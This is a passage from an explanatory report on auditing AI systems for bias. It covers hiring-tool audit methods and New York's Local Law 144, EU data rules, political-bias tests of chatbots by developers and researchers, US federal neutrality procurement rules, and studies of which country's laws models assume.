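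Karvonen and Marks tried to identify what a cue signals to a model by examining the model's internal activity. They removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Several models favoured the Black colleges' alumni, but this could also have reflected differences in the colleges' prestige or location. The researchers had used separate texts, in which people's names signalled their race, to find a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished Black people from White people. When they set this pattern to a neutral midpoint, most of the college effect disappeared, which is good evidence that the models were treating the college partly as a sign of race. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial models seldom have.

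### Choosing which cases to test

Requests to a model cost money, and companies may limit how many an outsider can send. An auditor who picks inputs at random uses many of those requests on inputs that reveal little. Active auditing chooses the next inputs based on the model's responses so far.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a model that scores comments for toxicity. The audit measured the difference between two groups in how reliably the model scores toxic comments above harmless ones. The auditor starts with a large pool of comments whose toxicity and target group are already known, and sends a small sample to the model. The auditor then trains two small stand-in models to reproduce the scores received so far, pushing one towards the largest group difference that fits those scores and the other towards the smallest. The true difference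 should lie between these two estimates. The auditor runs both stand-ins on the rest of the pool, which requires no further requests to the audited model, and sends that model the comments on which they disagree most. The new scores rule out some possible differences, and the auditor repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

Active auditing took 144 requests on average to estimate the difference to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced by group. But the researchers had built a severe bias into that model. When they audited how GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from short biographies, active auditing needed 340 requests and balanced sampling needed 1,748. For a looser target of 0.05, they needed 148 and 212. The stand-ins also imitated GPT-4.1-mini less well, so the true difference fell outside the estimated range more often. Active auditing uses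 fewer requests but requires more computing by the auditor, and it works only if someone has already recorded the right answers and each person's group.

### When nobody recorded the group

An audit of real decisions needs applicants' demographic records, but many applicants decline to state their race or sex. A paired test avoids this problem because the auditor invents the applicants.

Auditors can calculate how much people with missing demographic data could change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.80, and another 20 applicants have no recorded sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120, or 33%, and the ratio would be 0.67. If it selected them all, the rate would be 60 / 120, or 50%, and the ratio would be 1.00. Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to published audits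 of hiring tools and found that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. They acknowledge that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these people had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Another response is to guess each person's group from their name, sometimes combined with their address. Random mistakes in these guesses make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 0.76, and the two groups are equally large. If the guesses are right 80% of the time for both groups, the people labelled A include some from B, and their selection rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 38% = 47.6%. The rate for those labelled B is 40.4%. The ratio rises to 0.85, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

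Guessing group membership from names can also exaggerate a gap if the tool selects people with distinctive names less often. Suppose half of group B have distinctive names and the tool selects 30% of them, while it selects 50% of everyone else. Group B's true selection rate is 40%, so its ratio to the rate for other groups is 0.80. An auditor who assigns only people with distinctive names to B will report 30 / 50 = 0.60. When a group is small, even an accurate method can assign mostly non-members to it. If 5% of applicants belong to a group and the method flags 90% of them along with 5% of everyone else, more than half of the people it flags are not members.

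An auditor can reduce these errors by asking a random sample of applicants which demographic group they belong to and comparing their answers with the guessed groups. The comparison has to include the tool's decisions, because the auditor can't tell from overall accuracy whether the error rate differs between selected and rejected applicants.

### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 uses the impact ratio to test automated hiring and promotion tools for bias. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* explains that employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and candidates have received notice. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit with selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the selection rate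 is the share of a group scoring above the median. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

The law does not require any particular result, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. It does not cover age or disability, and an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law also applies only if the tool plays a predominant role in the decision. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* notes that employers can avoid it by having managers play that role instead.

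This makes compliance difficult to measure. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, found only 13 distinct audit reports. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, and outsiders cannot tell which. Gerchick and colleagues later found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the earlier study, 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one places the audit in the 53%.

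In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company's published audit may include little or no data on its own applicants. The law also allows test data when there are too few real records, and one audit used scores from a random number generator, so its results revealed nothing about the tool.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that state auditors checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for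 a firm that carries out such audits, reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal outcomes without proof of intent, the kind of case where the four-fifths rule matters most. But private lawsuits continue. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age.

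### Sensitive data in the European Union

Checking real decisions for racial bias requires data on race, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations to process data about ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This ban does not cover sex or age. The GDPR also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, and Hartmann and colleagues note that large audits can conflict with this requirement.

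Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, makes an exception for bias testing. Providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for recruitment and credit scoring, may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

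As adopted, the exception covers only the system's provider, so employers who use the tool and independent researchers need another legal basis. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to users of AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. The same proposal would postpone the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026, so anyone planning an audit should check the amended text. A paired test with invented applicants avoids most of these problems because it uses no real person's data.

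### Everyday decisions by AI agents

These laws concentrate on a short list of important decisions. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, also make many small ones, such as whether to book by phone or online. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in these small decisions in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They took activities from a US survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write a scenario with two reasonable options for each activity. The same model then played 20 different characters from each racial, gender or political group and chose an option as each one. They measured bias as the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which the groups chose a given option.

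The researchers collected 506 scenarios with significant differences between groups. In one, only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character from the other political groups did. In another, every non-binary character made a name tag by hand instead of taking a printed one. In almost half of the scenarios, every member of at least one group chose the same option, although the characters had different backgrounds and personalities.

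The 506 scenarios cannot be used to estimate how common such differences are, because the researchers searched for differences and could replace a scenario that showed none up to three times. Even if no group ever differed, four tests at the 5% level would find a difference by chance in up to 19% of the 804 combinations tried, or about 150. Most of the differences are probably real, since two other models largely reproduced the pattern in the 306 scenarios used to check it. But the models were playing members of a group, and an agent that works for a real user may behave differently.

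Next, 500 Americans saw pairs of these scenarios and chose which one needed review more urgently, making 8,010 choices in all. Their choices can help developers decide what to investigate first, since no developer can investigate every difference that an automated search finds. Participants gave priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases in which a whole group had behaved identically. The size of the difference mattered only for political groups. However, when different people judged the same pair, they agreed only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

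Some participants' written explanations suggest that they dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they held. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an alarm when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend keeping dissenting views alongside the overall ranking and recruiting people from the groups the scenarios portray.

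## How is political bias measured when nobody agrees on what is neutral?

Unlike a paired test of names, a test for political bias has no widely accepted standard. People who want a neutral chatbot may still disagree about what it would write. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". An auditor therefore has to choose a definition, and that choice can determine the result.

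### Four standards and one answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the United States should keep the death penalty, and the chatbot replies, "I would keep it for the worst murders, but the risk of executing an innocent person is a serious objection." The table applies four common standards to this answer.

| Standard | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of opposite requests | Ask whether the country should abolish the death penalty, and compare the two answers | Passes if the other answer is just as full and just as hedged |
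| No volunteered opinion | Check whether the model states a political view as its own | Fails |
| Closeness to public or party positions | Compare the answer with polls or party programmes | Passes against US polls, fails in a country where every party opposes executions |
| Perception by each side | Ask supporters of each party which way the answer leans | Fails if both sides say it leans right |

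A majority of Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to the Gallup polls that Schaul cites in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). A chatbot that switched to a balanced summary would pass the opinion test but move away from the majority view.

A test for equal treatment can also reward a chatbot for contradicting itself. Asked whether the country should abolish the death penalty, a chatbot might reply, "I would abolish it, but the wish of victims' families for justice is a serious objection." Asked whether the country should keep the death penalty, it might say it would keep it, and again mention one serious objection. The pair could pass because the two answers have the same length, tone and number of caveats, even though the chatbot has just agreed with what each question proposed.

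### From quizzes to everyday requests

Early auditors gave language models the quizzes that people take to find out where they stand politically. The best known, the Political Compass, asks people how strongly they agree with a list of statements. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes how researchers in Munich and Hamburg concluded in 2023 that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation".

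Quizzes are easy to run, and an auditor can compare a model's answers directly with people's. But few users ask a chatbot to choose from a set of answers, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that such tests cover only a narrow slice of everyday use. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, add that voters usually ask a chatbot to do something, such as draft a letter, and seldom ask for its political views. A quiz would miss a model that looks neutral on an abstract left-right scale but writes environmentalist texts about climate and tough-on-crime texts about gangs. It would also miss a model that refuses to write a persuasive post but agrees to write a policy memo on the same issue. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also argue against placing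 models on a single axis.

Some tests still use political quizzes. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a quiz-based test of seven chatbots, in which only Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test that used statements from Danish candidate quizzes to place models on an economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian one. Because parties and candidates respond to the same statements, these quizzes are useful for measuring how close a model is to each party.

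Newer tests use requests that resemble what users type. An early, informal example was a request for a poem about a president. In April 2023, Brookings researchers confirmed that ChatGPT would write one about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. When they checked again in early May, it wrote both, which shows that a finding about a chatbot can go out of date within weeks.

IssueBench, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2026, turned this idea into a large test. It contains 3,916 writing templates taken from real users' requests, such as "write a blog post about X", and an auditor can replace X with any political issue.

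### What the developers measure

OpenAI's October 2025 test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics taken from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five versions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one emotionally charged version for each side. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal version includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country is "being invaded".

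An LLM judge, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias in each answer:

- dismissing the user's political view, beyond disagreeing about facts;
- amplifying the slant of the user's question;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer;
- refusing a political request without a valid reason.

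The judge scores each kind of bias and gives the answer a final score from 0 to 1, where a lower score means less bias. The scale is strict enough that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score 0.

OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models, and says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Stated opinions, one-sided coverage and amplified slant were the most common problems, while refusals and dismissals were rare.

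Charged liberal prompts affected the models more than charged conservative ones. This may reflect a political lean in the models, or the liberal prompts may have been more provocative. An auditor could separate the two explanations by having people from both parties rate how charged each prompt is, then comparing the models' responses to prompts with equal ratings.

OpenAI also applied the judge to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, homework and computer code. If one response in 200 were about politics (an invented figure), 0.01% of all responses would equal 2% of the political ones.

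Anthropic's November 2025 test measures whether a model treats opposing political sides equally. It works like the paired tests used for hiring, except that the auditor changes the political side instead of the applicant's name. One request in a pair might ask for an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an argument for the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and reviews of evidence.

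Another LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates each pair on three criteria. The first, even-handedness, is whether both answers are similarly deep and engaged and give similarly strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The other two criteria are whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, in 9% of cases. The Claude models refused in 3 to 5% of cases, and Grok 4 almost never did. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gave scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the leading models score so close to 100% that the test has little room left to distinguish them.

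The even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favors. Llama 4's 66% means only that it often gave unequal answers to opposite requests. A high score also doesn't mean that individual answers are balanced, because a model can treat two sides equally by arguing for each one without reservations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its answers.

The conditions also differed between models. Anthropic ran the Claude models, Grok and Llama with their developers' system prompts (the standing instructions that precede each conversation), but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's system prompt asks for political balance, and Anthropic found that system prompts can change the results noticeably. GPT-5 might therefore have scored higher with one, although Gemini came first without one. Both companies also used their own models as judges, though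 Anthropic got broadly similar results when it checked with GPT-5 as the judge.

### What readers perceive

To measure political bias, Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models from eight companies answered 30 political questions (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Participants compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

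On 18 of the 30 questions, participants perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a smaller left slant in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's models had the second strongest, even though the company advertises unbiased output. Participants' average ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models did not differ significantly from neutral.

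The most informative result is that Republicans and Democrats agreed that answers leaned left. If each side had accused the same answers of favouring the other, the ratings might have reflected the raters' politics more than the models' bias. Republicans' dislike of an answer can't explain why Democrats also thought it leaned left.

When the researchers instructed the models to take a neutral stance, participants saw less bias and rated the answers as better. On the death penalty, for example, an answer from one of Alibaba's models had supported abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

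### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, Schaul and the Washington Post asked newer models the same researchers' questions. They limited each answer to 30 words, and a reporter marked whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Post also asked every question five times and had a language model classify the answers, and the lean stayed fairly stable across attempts.

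OpenAI's model (GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*) gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It favoured higher taxes on the wealthy, a single public health insurer and the abolition of the electoral college. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its one-sided answers leaned left more often than right. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built with "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

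OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products. The word limit may explain part of the other models' results, since a model with room for only one argument has to choose. It cannot explain all of them, because Gemini usually fitted two sides into 30 words. The test also used only about 30 questions, so the 80% figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points when generalised to similar questions.

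### Closeness to the Swedish parties

Bruinsma and colleagues compared models with political parties before the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from online voter guides, which match people with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each of the 107 proposals with 77 IssueBench writing tasks, in neutral, favourable and unfavourable wordings, and gave the requests to six models, which produced 148,302 texts.

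An LLM judge scored each text from +2, wholly in favour of the proposal, to −2, wholly against. A model's position on an issue is its average score on the neutrally worded requests, excluding refusals. Its distance from a party is the gap between that position and the party's answer in the voter guide. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok averaged −0.46, which put it 1.54 from the Social Democrats (−2) and 2.46 from the Greens (+2).

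Across the 97 issues, all six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the large centre-left party, at average distances of 1.45 to 1.52. Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. After correction for multiple tests, no model was statistically significantly closer to one party than to another. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that no model has a clear party preference.

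The evidence for balance is weaker than this suggests. Grok's distance was 1.92 from the Left Party and 1.49 from the Social Democrats. If even a difference that large was not significant, the test had little power to detect smaller ones.

The distance measure also favours cautious parties. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would be 1 wherever the party answered "agree" or "disagree" and 2 wherever the party answered "completely agree" or "completely disagree". The closest party would be the one with the mildest answers, whatever its politics.

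A third problem is that the models often supported whatever proposal they were asked to write about. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. The wording may have contributed, since one of the "neutral" requests asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. If a model supports left-wing and right-wing proposals alike, its results will average out to the middle.

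The comparison between models is more reliable because all six received the same requests. Grok opposed the third legal gender and supported repealing the act more strongly than the others did, at +1.92. It also supported deporting dual citizens and imprisoning children more than the others did. In *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this with Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

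### Why one test finds a lean and another finds balance

OpenAI's models took part in all of these tests, with very different results.

| Test | Task | Result for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Answer neutral and slanted questions | Little bias, except on charged questions |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Help with opposite requests | 89% even-handed, fifth of six models |
| Hall, Westwood and Grimmer, 2025 | Answer 30 political questions | Strongest perceived left slant of eight companies |
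| Schaul, 2026 | Answer similar questions in 30 words | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026 | Write texts about Swedish policy proposals | Mostly balanced texts on 77 of 107 issues |

The tests used different versions of the models, which may explain some of the variation. For instance, participants in 2025 saw DeepSeek's models as seemingly neutral, but a newer DeepSeek model was among the most left-leaning in the Post's test. But the last two rows both cover OpenAI models from 2026, so changes between years are probably not the main reason those two results differ.

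The task probably matters more. "Should the country do X?" invites a position, and a 30-word limit makes it harder to give two. "Write an article about X" lets the model present both sides. A request to argue for one side tests only whether the model will comply. On average, the models complied with 83 to 93% of the explicit requests for a favourable text in the Swedish prompts, and with 97 to 99% of those for an unfavourable one.

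A model can lean strongly to one side by default and still treat opposite requests equally. Suppose it gives the left-wing view in 80 of 100 answers to open questions but writes equally good essays for both sides in 95 of 100 pairs of opposite requests. An auditor measuring its opinions would correctly report a large left lean, and an auditor measuring equal treatment would correctly report near-perfect balance. The first result matters more to people who ask a chatbot what they should think, and the second to people who already have a view and want help expressing it.

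The results of party-based tests also depend on which parties they use, since the same text about healthcare could be centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues report that all the models in a similar US test by Röttger and colleagues were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

Finally, the judge may itself be biased. Sakhawat and colleagues found that language models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A judge with this bias would find a left slant in balanced answers.

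### When the evidence favours one side

Equal treatment can be the wrong standard for a factual dispute. Suppose one user asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they don't. An accurate model can't give both users equally strong evidence, but Anthropic's definition of even-handedness calls for it to do so. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reports that, in some studies, models focused on factual accuracy appeared politically biased when the facts favored one side.

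Both developers have an answer to this objection. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only when several legitimate views exist. In Schaul's article, Hall argues that facts alone cannot settle most political questions because people must also apply their values. Two people can agree on how many murders the death penalty prevents and still disagree about whether the state should execute anyone.

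This narrows the problem, but somebody still has to decide which questions are settled, and people disagree about that too. In the Post's test, Gemini gave both sides when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. Whether an auditor would praise Gemini's answer depends on whether they see the question as open or as a matter of basic morality. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan researcher, told the Post that neutrality is only one value among several, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

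An auditor can reduce the difficulty by grading facts and values separately. Whether the death penalty deters murder is an empirical question, so both answers in a pair should describe the evidence in the same way, even if it helps one side. How much weight to give deterrence, justice or the risk of error is a question of values, on which the auditor can require equal treatment of both sides. The auditor should also publish a list of the claims they treat as settled so that others can challenge it.

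Perception tests have a similar weakness. Hall acknowledges in Harrison's article that users may see an accurate answer as slanted and an inaccurate one as neutral. He also notes that a neutral tone can favour the status quo. If a model always replies that an issue is complex and needs careful thought, people who want change may reasonably see its answers as biased.

### The US government's neutrality rule

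Neutrality has become a contract issue for companies that sell language models to the US government. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles" (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025). The truth-seeking principle requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. The ideological neutrality principle calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not regulate what companies offer to the public.

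The neutrality principle resembles the standard of no volunteered opinion but differs in two ways. It concerns what developers intend, and a test of a model's answers can show a lean but not whether anyone intended it. It also lets companies comply by disclosing ideological judgements, for example by publishing the system prompt, so a model with an openly declared lean might be acceptable. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma", which builds the government's side of a political dispute into its definition of neutrality. *AI's Political Architecture* points out that the order gives no method for measuring bias, which Hall and his colleagues' work would require.

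In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It told agencies to include the principles in new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Agencies must ask sellers for basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, and for a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also request the results of bias tests, such as tests using "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", but the guidance sets no pass mark. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it, and it is not binding for national security systems.

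The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, then drafted a standard contract clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June 2026 version dropped a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but still required models to follow the principles. In August, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations asked the GSA to remove that requirement. They argued that the government could use undefined terms such as "ideological neutrality" to put political pressure on developers.

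The final clause partly meets these objections. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. But the government may still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias, which they can do only if they measured bias before the change.

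According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause takes effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking process will follow. The executive order still applies, and contractors must supply documents and testing methods related to its principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias. But she told Will, in *'Hallelujah'* (2026), that she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. The clause leaves the government to decide what the phrase means, so a contractor could pass its own paired test and still fail a government test that uses another standard.

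## Which country's rules does a model assume?

A user types "unemployment insurance and its coverage" into a chatbot. In the United States, each state runs its own scheme, while in Germany a federal agency runs a national one. If the user has just lost a job in Berlin and the model describes the American system, the answer may be accurate for the United States but send the user looking for an office that does not exist in Germany.

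An auditor has to leave the country out of the request and record which one the model assumes. This is the model's jurisdictional default. Adding "in Germany" to the request shows what the model knows about German law, but not which country it would otherwise have assumed. Swapping one country for another, as a paired test swaps names, has the same problem.

### The Brown University audit

Wang and Suresh (2026) ran a test of this kind at Brown University, reported in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as tax, labour rights, healthcare and schooling, including the one on unemployment insurance, and removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies. A bilingual researcher prepared each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese. Seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, answered every prompt under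 three conditions: with no system prompt, with an instruction to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 answers (60 prompts × 2 languages × 7 models × 3 conditions).

One bilingual annotator labelled all the answers without seeing which model had written them. The researchers avoided an LLM judge because it might itself have assumed a particular country's rules. Five labels recorded whether an answer relied on American rules, Chinese rules, the rules of another single country or region, the rules of several, or only general principles. A sixth covered refusals and off-topic answers. A second coder labelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.78. On the simpler question of whether an answer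 relied on a single country, kappa was 0.72.

In the audit's best-known figures, 74.5% of answers to English prompts used American rules and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. Both figures come only from the third condition, where the model had to give a single answer. The table combines the seven models' results for each condition.

| System prompt | English prompts: American rules | Chinese prompts: Chinese rules |
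|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 51% |
| Helpful assistant | 25% | 45% |
| Only one answer | 75% | 53% |

Without an instruction to give one answer, the default to Chinese rules in Chinese was about twice as strong as the default to American rules in English, where most answers compared several countries or stayed general. The instruction tripled the American share but barely changed the Chinese share, partly because 43% of the answers to Chinese prompts still stayed general. A developer who tells a chatbot to be decisive may therefore create a strong American default in English without mentioning a country.

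The next table shows how often each model assumed its own developer's country, with the three conditions combined.

| Model | Developer's country | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 54% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 49% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | China | 7% | 48% |
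| Qwen3-8B | China | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | China | 3% | 68% |

The language of the prompt mattered far more than the developer's nationality. The Chinese developers' models chose American rules in 81% of cases when they had to give one answer in English, compared with 70% for the American developers' models.

All seven models leaned in the same direction in every condition, but by different amounts. In the one-answer condition, switching from English to Chinese raised the use of Chinese rules by an average of 58 percentage points among the four American models. Wang and Suresh also report the average with each model left out in turn, which implies that one of the four used Chinese rules in only one more answer out of 60, so the average is a poor guide to any particular chatbot. Several of the models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

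The labels do not show how many users the answers would mislead. An answer that opens with "In the United States" and one that mentions "your state's labor department" without naming a country both count as American, but only the first makes it clear to the user in Berlin that they need to ask again. The audit also has no label for answers that ask which country the user means, so it cannot show how often the models gave this safest response.

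### Is language the cause?

Wang and Suresh describe an association between prompt language and answers that users of these products would encounter whatever its cause. They do not claim that language alone causes the difference, because the two sets of prompts also differ in wording and companies may add hidden instructions that adapt answers to a user's apparent location.

The Chinese prompts also contain clues to the country. They use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, whereas Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional ones. The prompt on administrative appeals names a procedure that mainland law defines. Repeating the audit in traditional characters, with Taiwanese legal terms, would show how much of the default depends on the language and how much on such clues. Spanish or Arabic would be a harder test because each is an official language in many countries.

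Training data are a likely cause. English text on the web comes disproportionately from the United States, so a phrase like "income tax" often occurs near the names of American agencies. *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries* (2023) found that some summarisation models first trained on American legal data often wrote "United States" in summaries of Indian and British court judgments. A version with further training on British data did so less often. Counting country names is a crude measure, since a judgment may cite a foreign case, but the reduction after further training suggests that the data mattered.

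Whether a model favours its home country is a separate question from which country's rules it assumes. In *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025), four models rated countries and world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping and China higher than the other three models did, and higher in Chinese than in English. But it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and its highest-rated places were Taiwan and Japan. Mistral, a French company's model, did not rate Macron higher than the others did. The evidence for simple favouritism toward home countries is therefore weak.

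Chang and colleagues also told DeepSeek and GPT-4o to view a leader favourably or unfavourably. Both models agreed more with flattering false claims about leaders they were told to view favourably. Favouritism could therefore make answers less accurate, but it would not explain why a Chinese model describes American unemployment insurance to someone writing in English.

### Knowing one country's law less well

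A model may correctly assume Australia and still get Australian law wrong. To measure this fault, the auditor has to name the place.

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) used 100 legal problems from Reddit posts about housing, work, family, and crime or traffic, with obvious signs of location removed. The researchers told three models from late 2024 that the problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked each model to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. They ran each request ten times and kept the most frequent response. Two lawyers looked up the cited provisions and judged the summaries. The kappa for the lawyers' agreement was 0.66 on the answers that both labelled.

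| Place | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The differences between places are much larger than chance would produce. Curran and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, but only 0.5% of responses cited a law that did not exist. The errors were usually a wrong section number or an inaccurate summary of a real law. Some of the minor errors were just references to the wrong subsection.

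Larger places may generate more online text about their laws, which would give models more to learn from. In the Sydney answers, models made errors in 39% of references to the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, and in all 32 references to the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales. How a place organises its laws may also matter. The answers for Los Angeles cited 37 different laws and those for London cited 78, because California collects much of its law in a few large codes. A model may find the right Californian provision more easily without understanding Californian law any better.

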